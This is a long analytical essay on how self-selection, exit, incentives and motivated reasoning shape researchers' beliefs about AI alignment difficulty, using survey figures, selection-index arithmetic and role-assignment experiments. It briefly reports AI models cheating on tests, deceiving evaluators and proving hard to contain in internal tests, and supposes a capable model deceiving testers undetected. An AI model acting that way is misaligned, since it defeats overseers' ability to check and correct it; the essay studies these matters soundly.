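# Selection effects and motivated reasoning in researchers' beliefs about how hard AI alignment is

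## Which beliefs about alignment difficulty would suit whom

AI alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Small failures are familiar, such as when a model rewarded in training for passing a test learns to cheat on it. The larger worry is that people might not catch the errors and deceptions of systems far more capable than they are. Alignment difficulty is the amount of research, time and care it would take to align such systems, and opinions about it vary widely. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* places the possibilities on a scale from very easy to impossible, building on an idea from Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. According to *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, alignment also becomes harder to verify towards the upper end of the scale, so researchers could fail without finding out.

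Few people with informed opinions on the difficulty of alignment are disinterested. Many work at the labs that develop the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and hold shares or share options whose value depends on the company's commercial success. Others are paid by nonprofits that donors support because alignment might be hard, or have staked their reputations on campaigning to stop the development of such models. All of them have a conflict of interest, meaning a personal stake that could distort a judgement other people trust them to make. It is much harder to establish whether the stake does distort their judgement, and by how much.

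### What p(doom) measures

Surveys seldom ask directly how hard alignment is. They usually ask for p(doom), the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. The best-known version of this question, in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports these figures alongside its own.

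The same survey contains good evidence that this number does not measure difficulty. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 36% of respondents called alignment "harder" than other problems in AI and another 21% called it "much harder", even though the median credence in disaster was 5%. Respondents generally did not think alignment more valuable to work on today than other problems.

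Two people can agree about how hard alignment is and still disagree about how likely catastrophe is. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises: (1) it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals; (2) there will be strong incentives to do so; (3) aligned versions will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways; (5) the problem will grow until humanity has lost control entirely; and (6) that loss will amount to an existential catastrophe. Only the third premise is about how hard alignment is. Suppose two readers both give it a probability of 50%, but one gives the other five a combined probability of 60% and the other gives them 10%. Their estimates of catastrophe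 are then 30% and 5%.

The survey question is broader still, because it also covers disasters in which AI does exactly what its owners want. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the same question and offered four categories of primary cause, including loss of control over AI. Almost all the models chose loss of control, so the overlap with alignment may be large. But someone who fears a tyrant with obedient AI can think alignment is easy and still report a high p(doom).

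The figures also depend on different conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects three from people who work or have worked at labs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% with no time horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates can't be ranked by pessimism about alignment because their time horizons and assumptions differ. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also points out that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others use it to mean permanent disempowerment.

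P(doom) estimates also depend on how the question is worded, so their exact values deserve less trust. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) describes a 2022 survey in which the typical answer was 5% for AI causing extinction or something similarly severe, but 10% when the question specified that humanity had lost control of the AI, even though the narrower event cannot be more likely. AI Impacts' *Against a General Factor of Doom* suggests that temperament matters too, because people who are gloomy about one question concerning the future tend to be gloomy about many others, more consistently than one would expect from the separate arguments. A gap in p(doom) between two groups is therefore only a rough sign that they differ about alignment difficulty.

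### Five ways for a group to differ

If the staff of some lab really are less worried about alignment than university researchers, at least five processes could cause the difference, alone or in combination.

Selection on entry happens when people who already hold a belief are more likely to join. For example, the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard had a median p(doom) in the 40–60% band before the event, compared with 5% among AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also lists a slightly different question and more than two years of AI progress among the possible reasons for the gap.

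Selection on exit happens when people leave because their views no longer fit. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a public warning about the race to superintelligence. His departure presumably lowered the average level of worry among staff slightly.

Motivated reasoning can begin once people have joined. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, define it as people being more likely to reach conclusions they want to reach. People usually do this without noticing. For example, an engineer with valuable equity might check a discouraging alignment result for mistakes three times and an encouraging one only once.

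Joining a lab also gives researchers real information. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than two dozen sources described unreleased models that had proved difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests that outsiders could not observe.

Reporting bias is a gap between what people believe and what they say. Those sources spoke anonymously, so anyone who counted only signed statements would have missed their alarm.

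Entry and exit produce selection effects, which are differences that arise from who joins, stays or answers surveys. Motivated reasoning and information gained on the job produce treatment effects, which are changes of mind caused by membership in the group. Reporting bias can occur without any difference in belief. Little of this requires anyone to reason badly. A group's beliefs can drift far from everyone else's simply because discouraged members leave, even if each member weighs the evidence well.

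Motivated reasoning is harder to identify than accusers tend to suppose. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* describes a 2025 proof by the political scientist Andrew Little. If an observer has only a proxy for people's motives, such as their political party, and does not know their prior beliefs, the beliefs they express could always have come from someone with different priors and no motive. A safety researcher who dismisses encouraging results may be protecting an identity, or may already have had good reasons to doubt that such results carry over to stronger systems. Experimenters can get round the problem by varying the order in which people receive information, since order should not affect an unbiased reasoner's final belief. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) uses this method. It would be hard to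 apply to a lab engineer, because no one can easily randomise whether the engineer sees the evidence before or after receiving share options.

Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, wrote of AI developers that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Nolan reported. Senior employees probably hold more equity, so financial self-interest alone would make them less concerned. They may be more concerned because they see more, or, in Anthropic's case, because they were already worried when they joined early a company that has long presented itself as the lab most concerned with safety. The remark is one employee's impression, with no count to support it.

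### Where extra effort counts most

People often suspect that lab employees would like alignment to be easy. They also suspect that safety researchers would like it to be hard, which is too simple, as a little mathematics shows.

Let p be the chance that alignment succeeds, E the effort that goes into it, and D its difficulty. Suppose success follows a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that climbs slowly at first, steeply in the middle and slowly again near certainty:

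p = 1 / (1 + e^(D − αE))

Here α is a constant for how far one unit of effort moves the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Differentiating with respect to effort gives the marginal value of a little more work:

dp/dE = α · p(1 − p)

This is the "hidden-difficulty model" from *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), an essay by the research organisation Forethought, except that difficulty replaces the essay's baseline term. Forethought built the model to compare work on humanity's survival with work on making the future go very well, but the algebra doesn't depend on those subjects.

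The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5, about 0.05 when p is 0.95, and about 0.02 when p is 0.02. A research programme that raises the log-odds of success by 0.1 therefore adds about 2.5 percentage points to the chance of success if that chance starts at 50%, less than half a point if it starts at 95%, and about a fifth of a point if it starts at 2%. A safety researcher who wants to feel useful thus has a motive to believe that alignment is hard enough to need their work but tractable enough for that work to help. They have no motive to conclude that the problem is nearly hopeless, since that would devalue their work even more than near-certain success would.

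The belief that suits the technical researcher is that p itself is near 0.5. An overall estimate of 50% is not enough, because someone might be unsure whether alignment is easy or almost impossible and split the difference. When credence is spread over several values of p, Forethought shows that the expected value of p(1 − p) equals the mean times one minus the mean, less the variance of the distribution. If half of one's credence is on p = 0.95 and half on p = 0.05, the mean is 0.5 but the variance is 0.2025. The expected value is then 0.0475, the same as for a person certain that the chance of success is 95%.

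The calculation assumes that α is the same at every value of p, which could easily be false. If alignment looks hopeless because nobody understands the problem, a year of research might move the log-odds less than it would elsewhere, or one conceptual advance might move them a great deal. Forethought acknowledges that α varies enormously between problems and can vary within one. A pessimist could also keep up morale by measuring contributions in log-odds instead of probability, since a unit of effort then counts equally at 2% and at 50%.

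Someone campaigning for a halt to advanced AI development faces a different calculation from a technical researcher. Let h be the chance of a halt, and suppose, generously, that a halt is certain to prevent disaster. The overall chance of a good outcome is then h + (1 − h)p, so each percentage point added to h raises that chance by 1 − p of a point. That is 0.98 of a point when p is 0.02 and 0.05 when p is 0.95. Campaigning therefore looks steadily better as the prospects for alignment get worse. For someone making AI systems more powerful, the case for carrying on gets stronger as p rises.

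People can be biased without thinking about money. They may want to look forward to a bright future. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* also suggests that bias could come from attachment to a theory or from pride in being willing to face doom. Such pride might make a safety researcher much more pessimistic than the comfortable middle position, despite the wish to be useful.

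### Predictions fixed in advance

With that many motives available, one can explain any belief. This objection came up in an online argument over a forecasting study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, in which superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions) gave far lower odds of AI-caused extinction than specialists did. One participant attributed the gap to incentives, since safety researchers' job security and status depend on the risk being high. Another replied that this kind of explanation is too easy to vary. AI developers gain money and status if the risk is low, so the same reasoning can explain the opposite belief, and it works equally well for nuclear war or climate change. Selection effects can likewise be used to explain away either group's estimates. Perhaps only people with high estimates become safety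 researchers, or perhaps forecasters with high estimates had already left to work on safety, leaving those with lower ones.

Most incentive stories, as people tell them, seem able to explain opposite beliefs, so a critic who relies on them learns nothing from hearing either one. If a lab engineer says alignment is going well, the critic can attribute the claim to the engineer's equity in the lab. If the same engineer says the product might kill everyone, the critic can call it marketing, because it implies the product is very powerful.

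Incentives may still have an effect, but anyone who alleges bias should state beforehand which group they mean, which belief would suit it, and what observation would count against the allegation. Under the arithmetic above, different beliefs are convenient for different groups, which rules out some of the sign-flipping. The table lists such commitments for four groups, including capabilities researchers, the lab employees who work on making models more powerful.

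| Group | Belief that would suit it | Observation that would count against the bias explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities researchers | Alignment is easy, or ordinary engineering will take care of it | Among people with equal access to unreleased models, those with more equity are no more optimistic |
| Safety staff at labs | Difficulty is middling, and the decisive work needs a lab's own models | Many conclude that work inside labs cannot succeed in time, and say so while still employed there |
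| Safety researchers at nonprofits | Difficulty is middling, but too great for labs to manage unaided | Their estimates match those of equally well-read people whose income and standing do not depend on the answer |
| Campaigners for a halt | Alignment is close to impossible in the time available | Their estimates fall after good technical news, even though they go on campaigning |

The comparison for capabilities researchers holds access equal because access and equity could push beliefs in opposite directions. If insiders grow alarmed despite owning shares, that is evidence against the idea that money determines what they believe, but money might still have reduced their alarm.

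Safety staff can make statements that seem to go against their own interests but do so only slightly. Hubinger has said publicly that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. That may go against the company's interests, but it also implies that Hubinger's own job, leading an alignment team, badly needs doing, which roughly fits the middling-difficulty prediction. Some of the insiders in Mills's account go further and want companies to stop training new models entirely. That would be much stronger evidence if they were safety staff, but they are anonymous, so readers cannot tell what they do or what they own. All these statements were public before the predictions above were made, so they can illustrate the predictions but not test them.

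The prediction that campaigners for a halt will think alignment nearly impossible is less secure than it looks, because their case does not depend on that belief. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for stopping through global coordination and cites some moderate estimates of the chance of catastrophe, including 20% from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A campaigner who finds a 20% risk intolerable has little to gain from claiming that catastrophe is certain. It would also help to know what campaigners believed before they took up the cause. Estimates that were already extreme would suggest selection on entry, whereas estimates that rose afterwards could reflect either motivated reasoning or new evidence.

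## How self-selection can shift a group's beliefs without anyone reasoning badly

Selection on entry alone can make the researchers in a field far more worried than the public they are recruited from. With a few assumptions, one can calculate the gap it would produce, which is larger than most people would guess.

### The most worried tenth

Suppose everyone who could plausibly have gone into AI safety has a credence that AI will cause a disaster. The arithmetic is easier in log-odds, which can take any value and so can follow a bell curve, whereas credences must stay between 0 and 1. Suppose the log-odds are normally distributed with a mean of −2.2 (a credence of 10%) and a standard deviation of 1.5, so that about two-thirds of people have credences between 2% and 33%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they aren't absurd. The median credence in this imaginary population is 10% and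 the mean is 17%, while the 2023 survey of AI researchers found a median of 5% and a mean of 16%.

Now suppose the most worried tenth join the field and everyone else finds other work. The cutoff for the top tenth of a normal curve is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so the least worried joiner has log-odds of −0.28, or a credence of 43%. The average joiner's lead over the population, in standard deviations, is

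k = φ(t) / q

where q is the share who join, t is the cutoff and φ(t) is the height of the standard normal curve at the cutoff. The formula works because the slope of that curve at any point z is −z·φ(z). Adding up z·φ(z) over everyone above the cutoff therefore gives φ(t), and dividing by the share who joined turns the total into an average. Here φ(t) is 0.1755 and q is 0.1, so k is 1.755.

Breeders use the same formula when they pick the best animals or plants to breed. *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection* sets it out, and Groen Kennisnet's *9.5.1 Appendix*, a reference table, lists k for shares from 0.01% to 50%. In the AI example, the lead is 1.755 × 1.5 = 2.63 in log-odds, so the average joiner is at −2.2 + 2.63 = 0.43, a credence of 61%.

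Joiners also agree with one another far more than the population does. According to *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection*, selection multiplies the variance by 1 + k(t − k), which is 0.17 here. The middle 80% of joiners have credences between 45% and 78%, compared with under 2% to 43% for the middle 80% of the population. A newcomer would find that almost every colleague puts the chance of disaster at around 50% or higher, and could easily mistake this for a consensus people had reached by argument.

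The model applies equally to optimists. If the least worried tenth of the same population went to work on making AI models more powerful, their average credence would be 0.8%.

How far an outsider should discount the 61% depends on why opinions differed in the first place. Suppose half the variance comes from the evidence people have seen and half from temperament, such as a general tendency to gloom, and that the two are independent. A person's log-odds are then

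L = −2.2 + A + B

where A is the contribution of evidence and B that of temperament, each with a variance of 1.125 (half of 1.5²). Joiners have an average A + B of 2.63. Since A and B vary equally, the best guess is that each supplied half of this, or 1.32. Removing the temperament part leaves −2.2 + 1.32 = −0.88, which is a credence of 29%.

Breeders make this correction too. The offspring of selected parents exceed the original population's average by less than their parents did, because heredity accounts for only part of the parents' lead (UC Santa Cruz, *Side Box 3.1. Heritability, Selection Differential, and Response to Selection*). In the model, evidence corresponds to heredity. The table shows the same calculation for fields of different sizes.

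| Share of the population that joins | Average joiner's lead, in standard deviations | Average joiner's credence | The same with temperament removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.798 | 27% | 17% |
| 20% | 1.400 | 48% | 24% |
| 10% | 1.755 | 61% | 29% |
| 1% | 2.665 | 86% | 45% |

Nobody knows how much of the variance comes from evidence and how much from temperament. The corrected figure for the top tenth would be 18% if evidence accounted for a quarter of the variance, and 44% if it accounted for three-quarters. AI Impacts noticed that people who are gloomy about one question tend to be gloomy about others, which suggests a way to measure the split. If people's answers about unrelated risks predict their answers about AI, temperament probably explains some of the variance.

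The standard deviation is the part of the normal-distribution assumption that matters most. The model reproduces both the median and the mean of the 2023 survey only with a standard deviation of about 2.4. The most worried tenth would then average 78% before the correction and 30% after it. Real opinions might have thicker tails than a normal distribution, which would make joiners even more extreme.

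Gloomy people may seek out gloomy papers, so the evidence they have seen may partly reflect their temperament. If it does, the two are not independent, and 29% is still too high.

The single threshold is probably the least realistic assumption. People also go into AI safety because their friends did, because they like mathematics or because someone offered them a job. If worry has a correlation of only 0.5 with whatever determines who joins, the joiners' lead is half as large. Their average credence would be 29% before correction and 18% after. AI Impacts has tried to estimate this kind of selection bias from survey data.

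### Five plausible steps

The threshold model treats people's opinions as fixed before they join. In practice, people form opinions by listening to arguments, and they can stop listening at any point. The economist Philip Trammell described the consequences in an essay quoted at length in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025).

In Trammell's account, a person hears a first round of arguments for an unusual claim, such as that AI safety research is the best use of philanthropic money. The arguments seem to them as strong as they really are, plus or minus a random error that averages zero. Anyone who is unimpressed stops studying the claim. The others explain their remaining objections to an advocate, who answers with a second round of arguments, and so on. Eventually most people who have studied the claim in depth believe it, but largely because the unconvinced stopped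 studying it.

The effect is stronger when the case is a long chain of reasoning in which each step sounds plausible by itself. Suppose there are five steps and 80% of the people who hear each one accept it, regardless of how they reacted to the others. Starting with 1,000 people chosen at random:

| Step | People who hear it | People who reject it and leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 2 | 800 | 160 |
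| 3 | 640 | 128 |
| 4 | 512 | 102 |
| 5 | 410 | 82 |

That leaves 328 believers, or 33% of the original 1,000 people (0.8⁵). Making everyone go through every step would not raise the number. But 80% of those who reach the last step believe the claim, so anyone who asks well-read people will find that a large majority agree.

The 672 sceptics are in a weak position because they disagree about which step is wrong. The 160 who left at step two are outnumbered four to one among people who have heard that step, and the same ratio holds at every other step. A believer can therefore truthfully tell any sceptic that most people who have considered their objection reject it, even though two-thirds of a random audience would be sceptics.

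The same thing happens whether the claim is true or false. Suppose step two is false, so only 60% of hearers accept it. The number of believers falls from 328 to 246, but the share of believers among those who reach step five is still 80%. In this example, an outsider can't learn anything about step two from agreement among people who know the whole argument, because the people who could have revealed the problem have left.

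A chain of optimistic steps would work the same way. A lab engineer might think that current models mostly behave well, that the methods used to train them will keep working on stronger models, that tests would catch any exceptions, and that aligned systems could then help align their successors. People who doubt one of these steps have a reason not to apply to a lab, or to leave one. Those who remain will be unconvinced by the objections of people who left or never applied.

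One safeguard is to give every step a probability and multiply them, as Carlsmith did with six premises. A reader who thinks each of five steps is 80% likely, given the earlier ones, then puts the chance that all five are true at about 33%, instead of treating each accepted step as settled. Some safety researchers reply that this method biases estimates downwards, because a disaster could happen by routes the chain leaves out. They may be right, which would be a reason to add the other routes, but people can also drop out partway through the arguments for those.

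The 33% figure also depends on each person's reactions to different steps being unrelated. If the same 80% of people accept every step, then 80% of a random audience will end up convinced, and every sceptic will leave at step one. More realistically, half the audience might have a 95% chance of accepting each step and the other half a 65% chance. The first step still persuades 80% overall, but 44% of the audience accept all five, and about 90% of those who reach the last step accept it. More than four-fifths of those who reach the last step come from the easily persuaded half.

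They may be easily persuaded because they know more about machine learning, in which case their agreement deserves more weight than it would if reactions were independent. Or they may just enjoy this kind of argument, in which case their agreement deserves less. An acceptance rate that climbs from one step to the next suggests that reactions are correlated, but it doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

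Raemon, a user of the online forum LessWrong, objected that critics of AI risk engaged poorly with the arguments. Raemon had been wary of the case for worry because it was complicated and a clever arguer might make it persuasive even if it were false. Raemon's mind changed over four years, partly because replies from people such as the economist Robin Hanson seemed to miss the main points. Weak criticism is some evidence for a claim, but Trammell's model also predicts it. Someone who stopped at step two has never heard steps three to five and will look badly informed about them even if step two is false. Critics who continued past step two are much more informative. Raemon thinks that some now exist, and that their counterarguments don't show AI to be safe, though a few might change which precautions make sense.

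Charlie Steiner, another commenter, doubted that people go through arguments one at a time, and suggested that they sample all of them at different rates until they get fed up with the subject. As Steiner says, this makes little difference to the result. In a more troubling comment, which Noosphere89 quotes, a user called 1a3orn argued that movements with a worse early step face fewer objections later, much as advance-fee scammers benefit from an implausible opening that puts off anyone likely to cause trouble. If only 20% of the audience accepted step one, about 100 people would be left to hear step five instead of 410. An abrasive leader has a similar effect, even if nobody intends it.

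One could test Trammell's model by choosing people regardless of their interest in the subject and having them hear all the arguments. Researchers have come closest to this with interviews and with forecasting tournaments in which the two sides had to read each other's arguments.

### Which arguments people go looking for

Even someone who hears every available argument hears only the ones people have found. This is one of the forecaster Nuño Sempere's main worries about very high estimates of AI risk, such as 80% by 2070. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), Sempere argues that a small, clever community had spent years developing arguments that advanced AI would be dangerous, while no community had put comparable work into arguments that it wouldn't. People who think the danger is nonsense usually work on something else. Sempere's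 own estimate of the risk was still about 10%.

One of Sempere's fellow forecasters compared the situation to Christian theology, which has far more full-time defenders than full-time opponents. The defenders have a prepared answer to every common objection and sincerely feel they win the debates. The same forecaster admitted that defenders of evolution, who were right, had also built up a stock of answers to creationists. So a lopsided debate is weak evidence for or against the conclusion.

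Suppose that the strengths of arguments for and against high risk follow the same normal curve. If people have found 100 arguments for and 10 against, the best argument for will typically be 2.5 standard deviations stronger than average, and the best one against only 1.5. Someone who compares the best argument on each side will think the case for high risk is clearly stronger, even though the arguments on both sides are equally strong on average.

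Someone replying to Sempere argued that such an imbalance matters less as a field matures, because the thousandth new argument adds much less than the tenth. The calculation supports this, but the gap closes slowly. With 1,000 arguments for and 100 against, the best ones are still 0.7 standard deviations apart, down from 1.0. They also pointed out, fairly, that sceptics had put in plenty of effort, but mostly the shallow effort that goes into opinion columns. Some selection also works in the opposite direction, because a responsible person wouldn't publish a detailed account of how easily someone could build a catastrophic system, even though it would be a strong argument for worry.

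Sempere's complaint was already starting to go out of date in 2023, when the foundation then known as Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, held an essay contest to find considerations that might change its views. Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) puts the prize money at $225,000. Coefficient Giving's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* lists winning essays that included "Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default" and "Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn", which disputes the idea that AI systems will suddenly become both much more capable and misaligned. The foundation gave another $75,000 to the organisers of a forecasting tournament that it called the best recent challenge to its outlook. However, prizes do not give critics a community, and a staff member said afterwards that the essays had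 not changed the judges' views much.

The labs have changed the picture more, since they employ full-time alignment researchers, some of whom are optimists. Jan Leike of Anthropic argued in January 2026, in *Alignment is not solved*, that the problem increasingly looks solvable. Leike had been optimistic since at least 2022, but the post acknowledges inconvenient evidence, including models from several labs that cheated on tests or deceived evaluators. Anthropic also pays for the opposing case. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* began as an internal document at the company, and Leike was among those who commented on it. Both the optimist and the pessimist think alignment is unfinished, and the pessimist calls most current models pretty well aligned, so they disagree mainly about the future.

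Some people are now paid to look for good news about alignment. A narrower version of Sempere's worry is still plausible, because most lab money presumably goes toward making particular models behave well, not toward examining the general case for pessimism. Optimists at labs also have employers who would like them to be right, so the search for good news is as open to suspicion as the search for bad news. Two one-sided searches don't necessarily cancel out, especially for readers who follow only one of them.

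### People who leave and people who never apply

Some kinds of selection make the safety field less gloomy. Someone who studies alignment for a few months and decides it is hopeless will probably look for something else to do, and so will someone who decides it is trivial. Even if they have noticed something important, they won't spend the next ten years developing it. One forum comment compares them to a person who never becomes an engineer because they think bridges are too dangerous to build. That person isn't well informed about bridges, but their absence means that engineers' opinions come only from people who thought bridges were worth building.

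In the threshold model, the average credence falls surprisingly little when people who despair leave the field. If everyone with a credence above 75% gives up, the average among the remaining joiners falls from 61% to 56%, because few people had credences that high. The range of opinion changes more, since no one above 75% remains, and an outsider might take their absence as a sign that careful study rules out such views.

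The effect is different if people join according to how useful they expect to be. As the previous section explained, the value of an extra unit of work is proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 50%. Suppose people's chance of joining is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is their credence in disaster, and all of the danger comes from misalignment. The original population, whose mean credence is 17%, then produces a field with a mean of 28%, while a mirror-image population with a mean of 83% produces a field with a mean of 72%. This selection moves both means towards 50%, whatever the truth is.

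Self-selection would also produce a field full of people who believe that effort can reduce the risk. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, thinks existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% given political will for international coordination and serious investment in safety. He considers the risk very responsive to how hard people try. In the same article, Leike says that a solvable problem is not necessarily solved. These views are reasonable and may be correct, but they are also what one would expect from people still working on alignment, because those who held different views had less reason to stay.

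At labs, the main pressure is for worried people to leave or never apply. Departures shift a lab's average belief less than selective recruitment does, though some, such as Jacob Coxon's, attract attention. If a lab's staff start with the original distribution and the most worried tenth resign, the average among those left is only 0.195 standard deviations lower, by a rule that Groen Kennisnet gives for selecting more than half of a population. In credences, this is a fall from 10% to 7.6%. A lab that recruited only from the least worried tenth of the population would have started at 0.8%. The effect of departures can accumulate, however. If the most worried tenth left every year and the lab replaced them with people who restored the original spread around the new, lower average, the lab would go from 10% to 2.5% in five years.

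*Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2007) applies this idea to groups that suffer a shock. Eliezer Yudkowsky is an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, but the essay is about cults and political movements. Physicists can cool a cloud of atoms by letting the fastest ones escape, since these carry off more than their share of the energy. Yudkowsky suggests that when a prophecy fails or a scandal breaks, the most sceptical members similarly leave first. The remaining group is more fervent on average than before, although nobody has become more fervent. Departures alone can therefore produce the pattern usually attributed to cognitive dissonance, in which believers who have given up too much to admit a mistake talk themselves into believing more strongly.

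Suppose seven campaigners against AI development put the chance of disaster at 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, an average of 60%. An encouraging safety result comes out, and each of them sensibly lowers their estimate by five points. The two who are now below 40% leave to work on other things. The remaining five average 65%, so the group has become more pessimistic after good news even though every member responded to it correctly. A study of whether campaigners respond to good technical news should therefore follow the same individuals, including those who quit, rather than compare the group's average before and after.

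The evidence for this mechanism is thin. Yudkowsky's essay *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* relies on a few anecdotes: a member of a flying-saucer cult who walked out as soon as the saucer failed to arrive, the split among Ayn Rand's followers after her affair with Nathaniel Branden came out, and a mailing list that moved left after a few abusive members drove off the libertarians. The saucer cult comes from *When Prophecy Fails*, by Leon Festinger and colleagues, which argued that failed prophecies make believers recruit harder. A comment under the essay quotes a 2011 *Slate* article reporting that none of the later studies confirmed this, and that most groups made only minor adjustments to their beliefs. This counts against Festinger more than Yudkowsky, but it suggests that groups don't usually harden dramatically after a shock. For AI groups the mechanism is a reasonable guess,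 and testing it would require tracking the people who leave.

Lab founders are a much more selected group than their staff. A person who considers alignment close to impossible won't start a company to build very powerful AI, at least not with a clear conscience. Imagine ten equally capable people with the means to found a lab, whose opinions come from the original distribution. If any one of them can go ahead without the others, the least worried is the most likely to do so, and that person will typically have a credence of about 1%. The same problem occurs at auctions, where the winner tends to be whoever most overestimated the item's value.

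Founders motivated by safety are selected for a different set of beliefs. They must think that AI is dangerous, that alignment is manageable, and that their own team would manage it better than rivals who will build the technology anyway. Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe is consistent with those beliefs, but he could have reached it in many other ways. Founders' opinions matter more than those of other employees because founders choose the first staff and set out a public position that attracts some later applicants and puts off others. The views of a large company could therefore depend a good deal on which few people chose to start it.

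### When joiners know more

Selection doesn't always bias a group. If people join a field because they have better evidence than the public, their average belief may be far from the public's and much closer to the truth, and discounting it would be a mistake. In the threshold model, this happens when temperament plays no part, the evidence is sound and outsiders haven't seen it. An outsider should then move most of the way towards the joiners' 61%.

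But people can have more alarming evidence than others without having better evidence. Suppose there are ten studies of some method for supervising AI systems, six encouraging and four discouraging, and everybody reads three at random. One reader in thirty will read three discouraging ones. If only those readers join the field, all its members will believe the method doesn't work, and each will have drawn a fair conclusion from what they read. The threshold model's correction would not help here, because it removes only the effect of temperament. The 29% it produces would still be the view of people who saw unusually alarming evidence, and would leave out those who saw reassuring evidence and didn't join.

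This kind of bias can be corrected. When the members compare notes, they will find that they have all read the same four studies, and once they read the other six, it no longer matters which they saw first. The effect of temperament persists, since a gloomy person remains gloomy after reading everything. It is therefore useful to know whether people's estimates have changed much since they joined, and whether those who arrived with different views now agree more. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, because colleagues also influence one another, but if members still hold the estimates they arrived with, they have probably learned little from each other.

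A group may have good reasons to be closed. Yudkowsky cites Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who thought that a science makes real progress only after its practitioners stop explaining themselves to outsiders and take a shared body of technical knowledge for granted. Noosphere89 adds that when a few people are vastly better at a subject than everyone else, outsiders will struggle to tell a small group that is right from one that is wrong because of how its members selected themselves. This difficulty is worst in subjects like pure mathematics, where few people can follow the work. Noosphere89 quotes an interview that describes machine learning as more a matter of experiment and engineering, with success depending less on raw ability. That should make it easier for outsiders to check alignment researchers' claims about existing models, though not their claims about systems not yet built.

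## What experiments show about roles, incentives and belief

Because of selection effects, comparing lab staff with outsiders can't show how working at a lab changes people's beliefs. An experiment can isolate that effect by assigning roles at random. Nobody seems to have done this with AI researchers, but psychologists, economists and legal scholars have done it with students, debaters and paid advisers. Their results give some idea of how far a role can shift a belief.

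### A case that would persuade a stranger

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguished accuracy goals, where people want the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. A directional goal affects which memories and rules of thumb come to mind. Students who want to believe they will do well, for example, may recall more of their past successes than failures and invent theories about why their personality suits them to academic work. They feel objective because they have reasons, and don't notice that they would have found other reasons if they had wanted a different answer.

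According to Kunda, people reach the conclusion they want only if they can put together a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. When the evidence is strong enough, they accept conclusions they dislike.

This limit does little to constrain beliefs about how hard alignment is. A lab engineer can't easily believe that a model passed a test it failed. But if testers catch a model deceiving them, an optimist can argue that the tests work and developers can now fix the problem, while a pessimist can argue that a more capable model would have deceived the testers without getting caught. Either argument might persuade a stranger, and the systems that would settle the question don't exist yet.

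Wanting a particular conclusion can also make people reason better. Seth Herd's *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* describes an experiment by Dawson and colleagues (2002), who gave people a card puzzle that involves testing a rule. Most people get it wrong because they don't look for the card that could refute the rule. About 15% normally tested the rule properly, but about 50% did when the rule implied that they might die early or supported a negative stereotype about them. A safety researcher who finds a real flaw in an encouraging paper may likewise have been looking for one, and may have missed similar flaws in discouraging papers.

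### Plaintiffs and defendants

The best-known experiments on assigned roles use a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sues a car driver for $100,000. Both sides read the same 27 pages of testimony and know the other side has the same material. They then guess what a real judge awarded, with a reward for accuracy, and have 30 minutes to settle. If they fail, the judge's figure applies. Both sides pay legal fees for delay. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that plaintiffs' guesses in the early experiments averaged almost twice those of defendants.

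In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues then told some of their 94 participants which side they were on before they read the case, and told the others only afterwards. According to the results listed in *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021), learning the role first widened the gap between the two sides' guesses of the judge's award by about $25,500, and the gap between their ideas of a fair settlement by about $26,000. People who learned their role after reading showed no self-serving bias.

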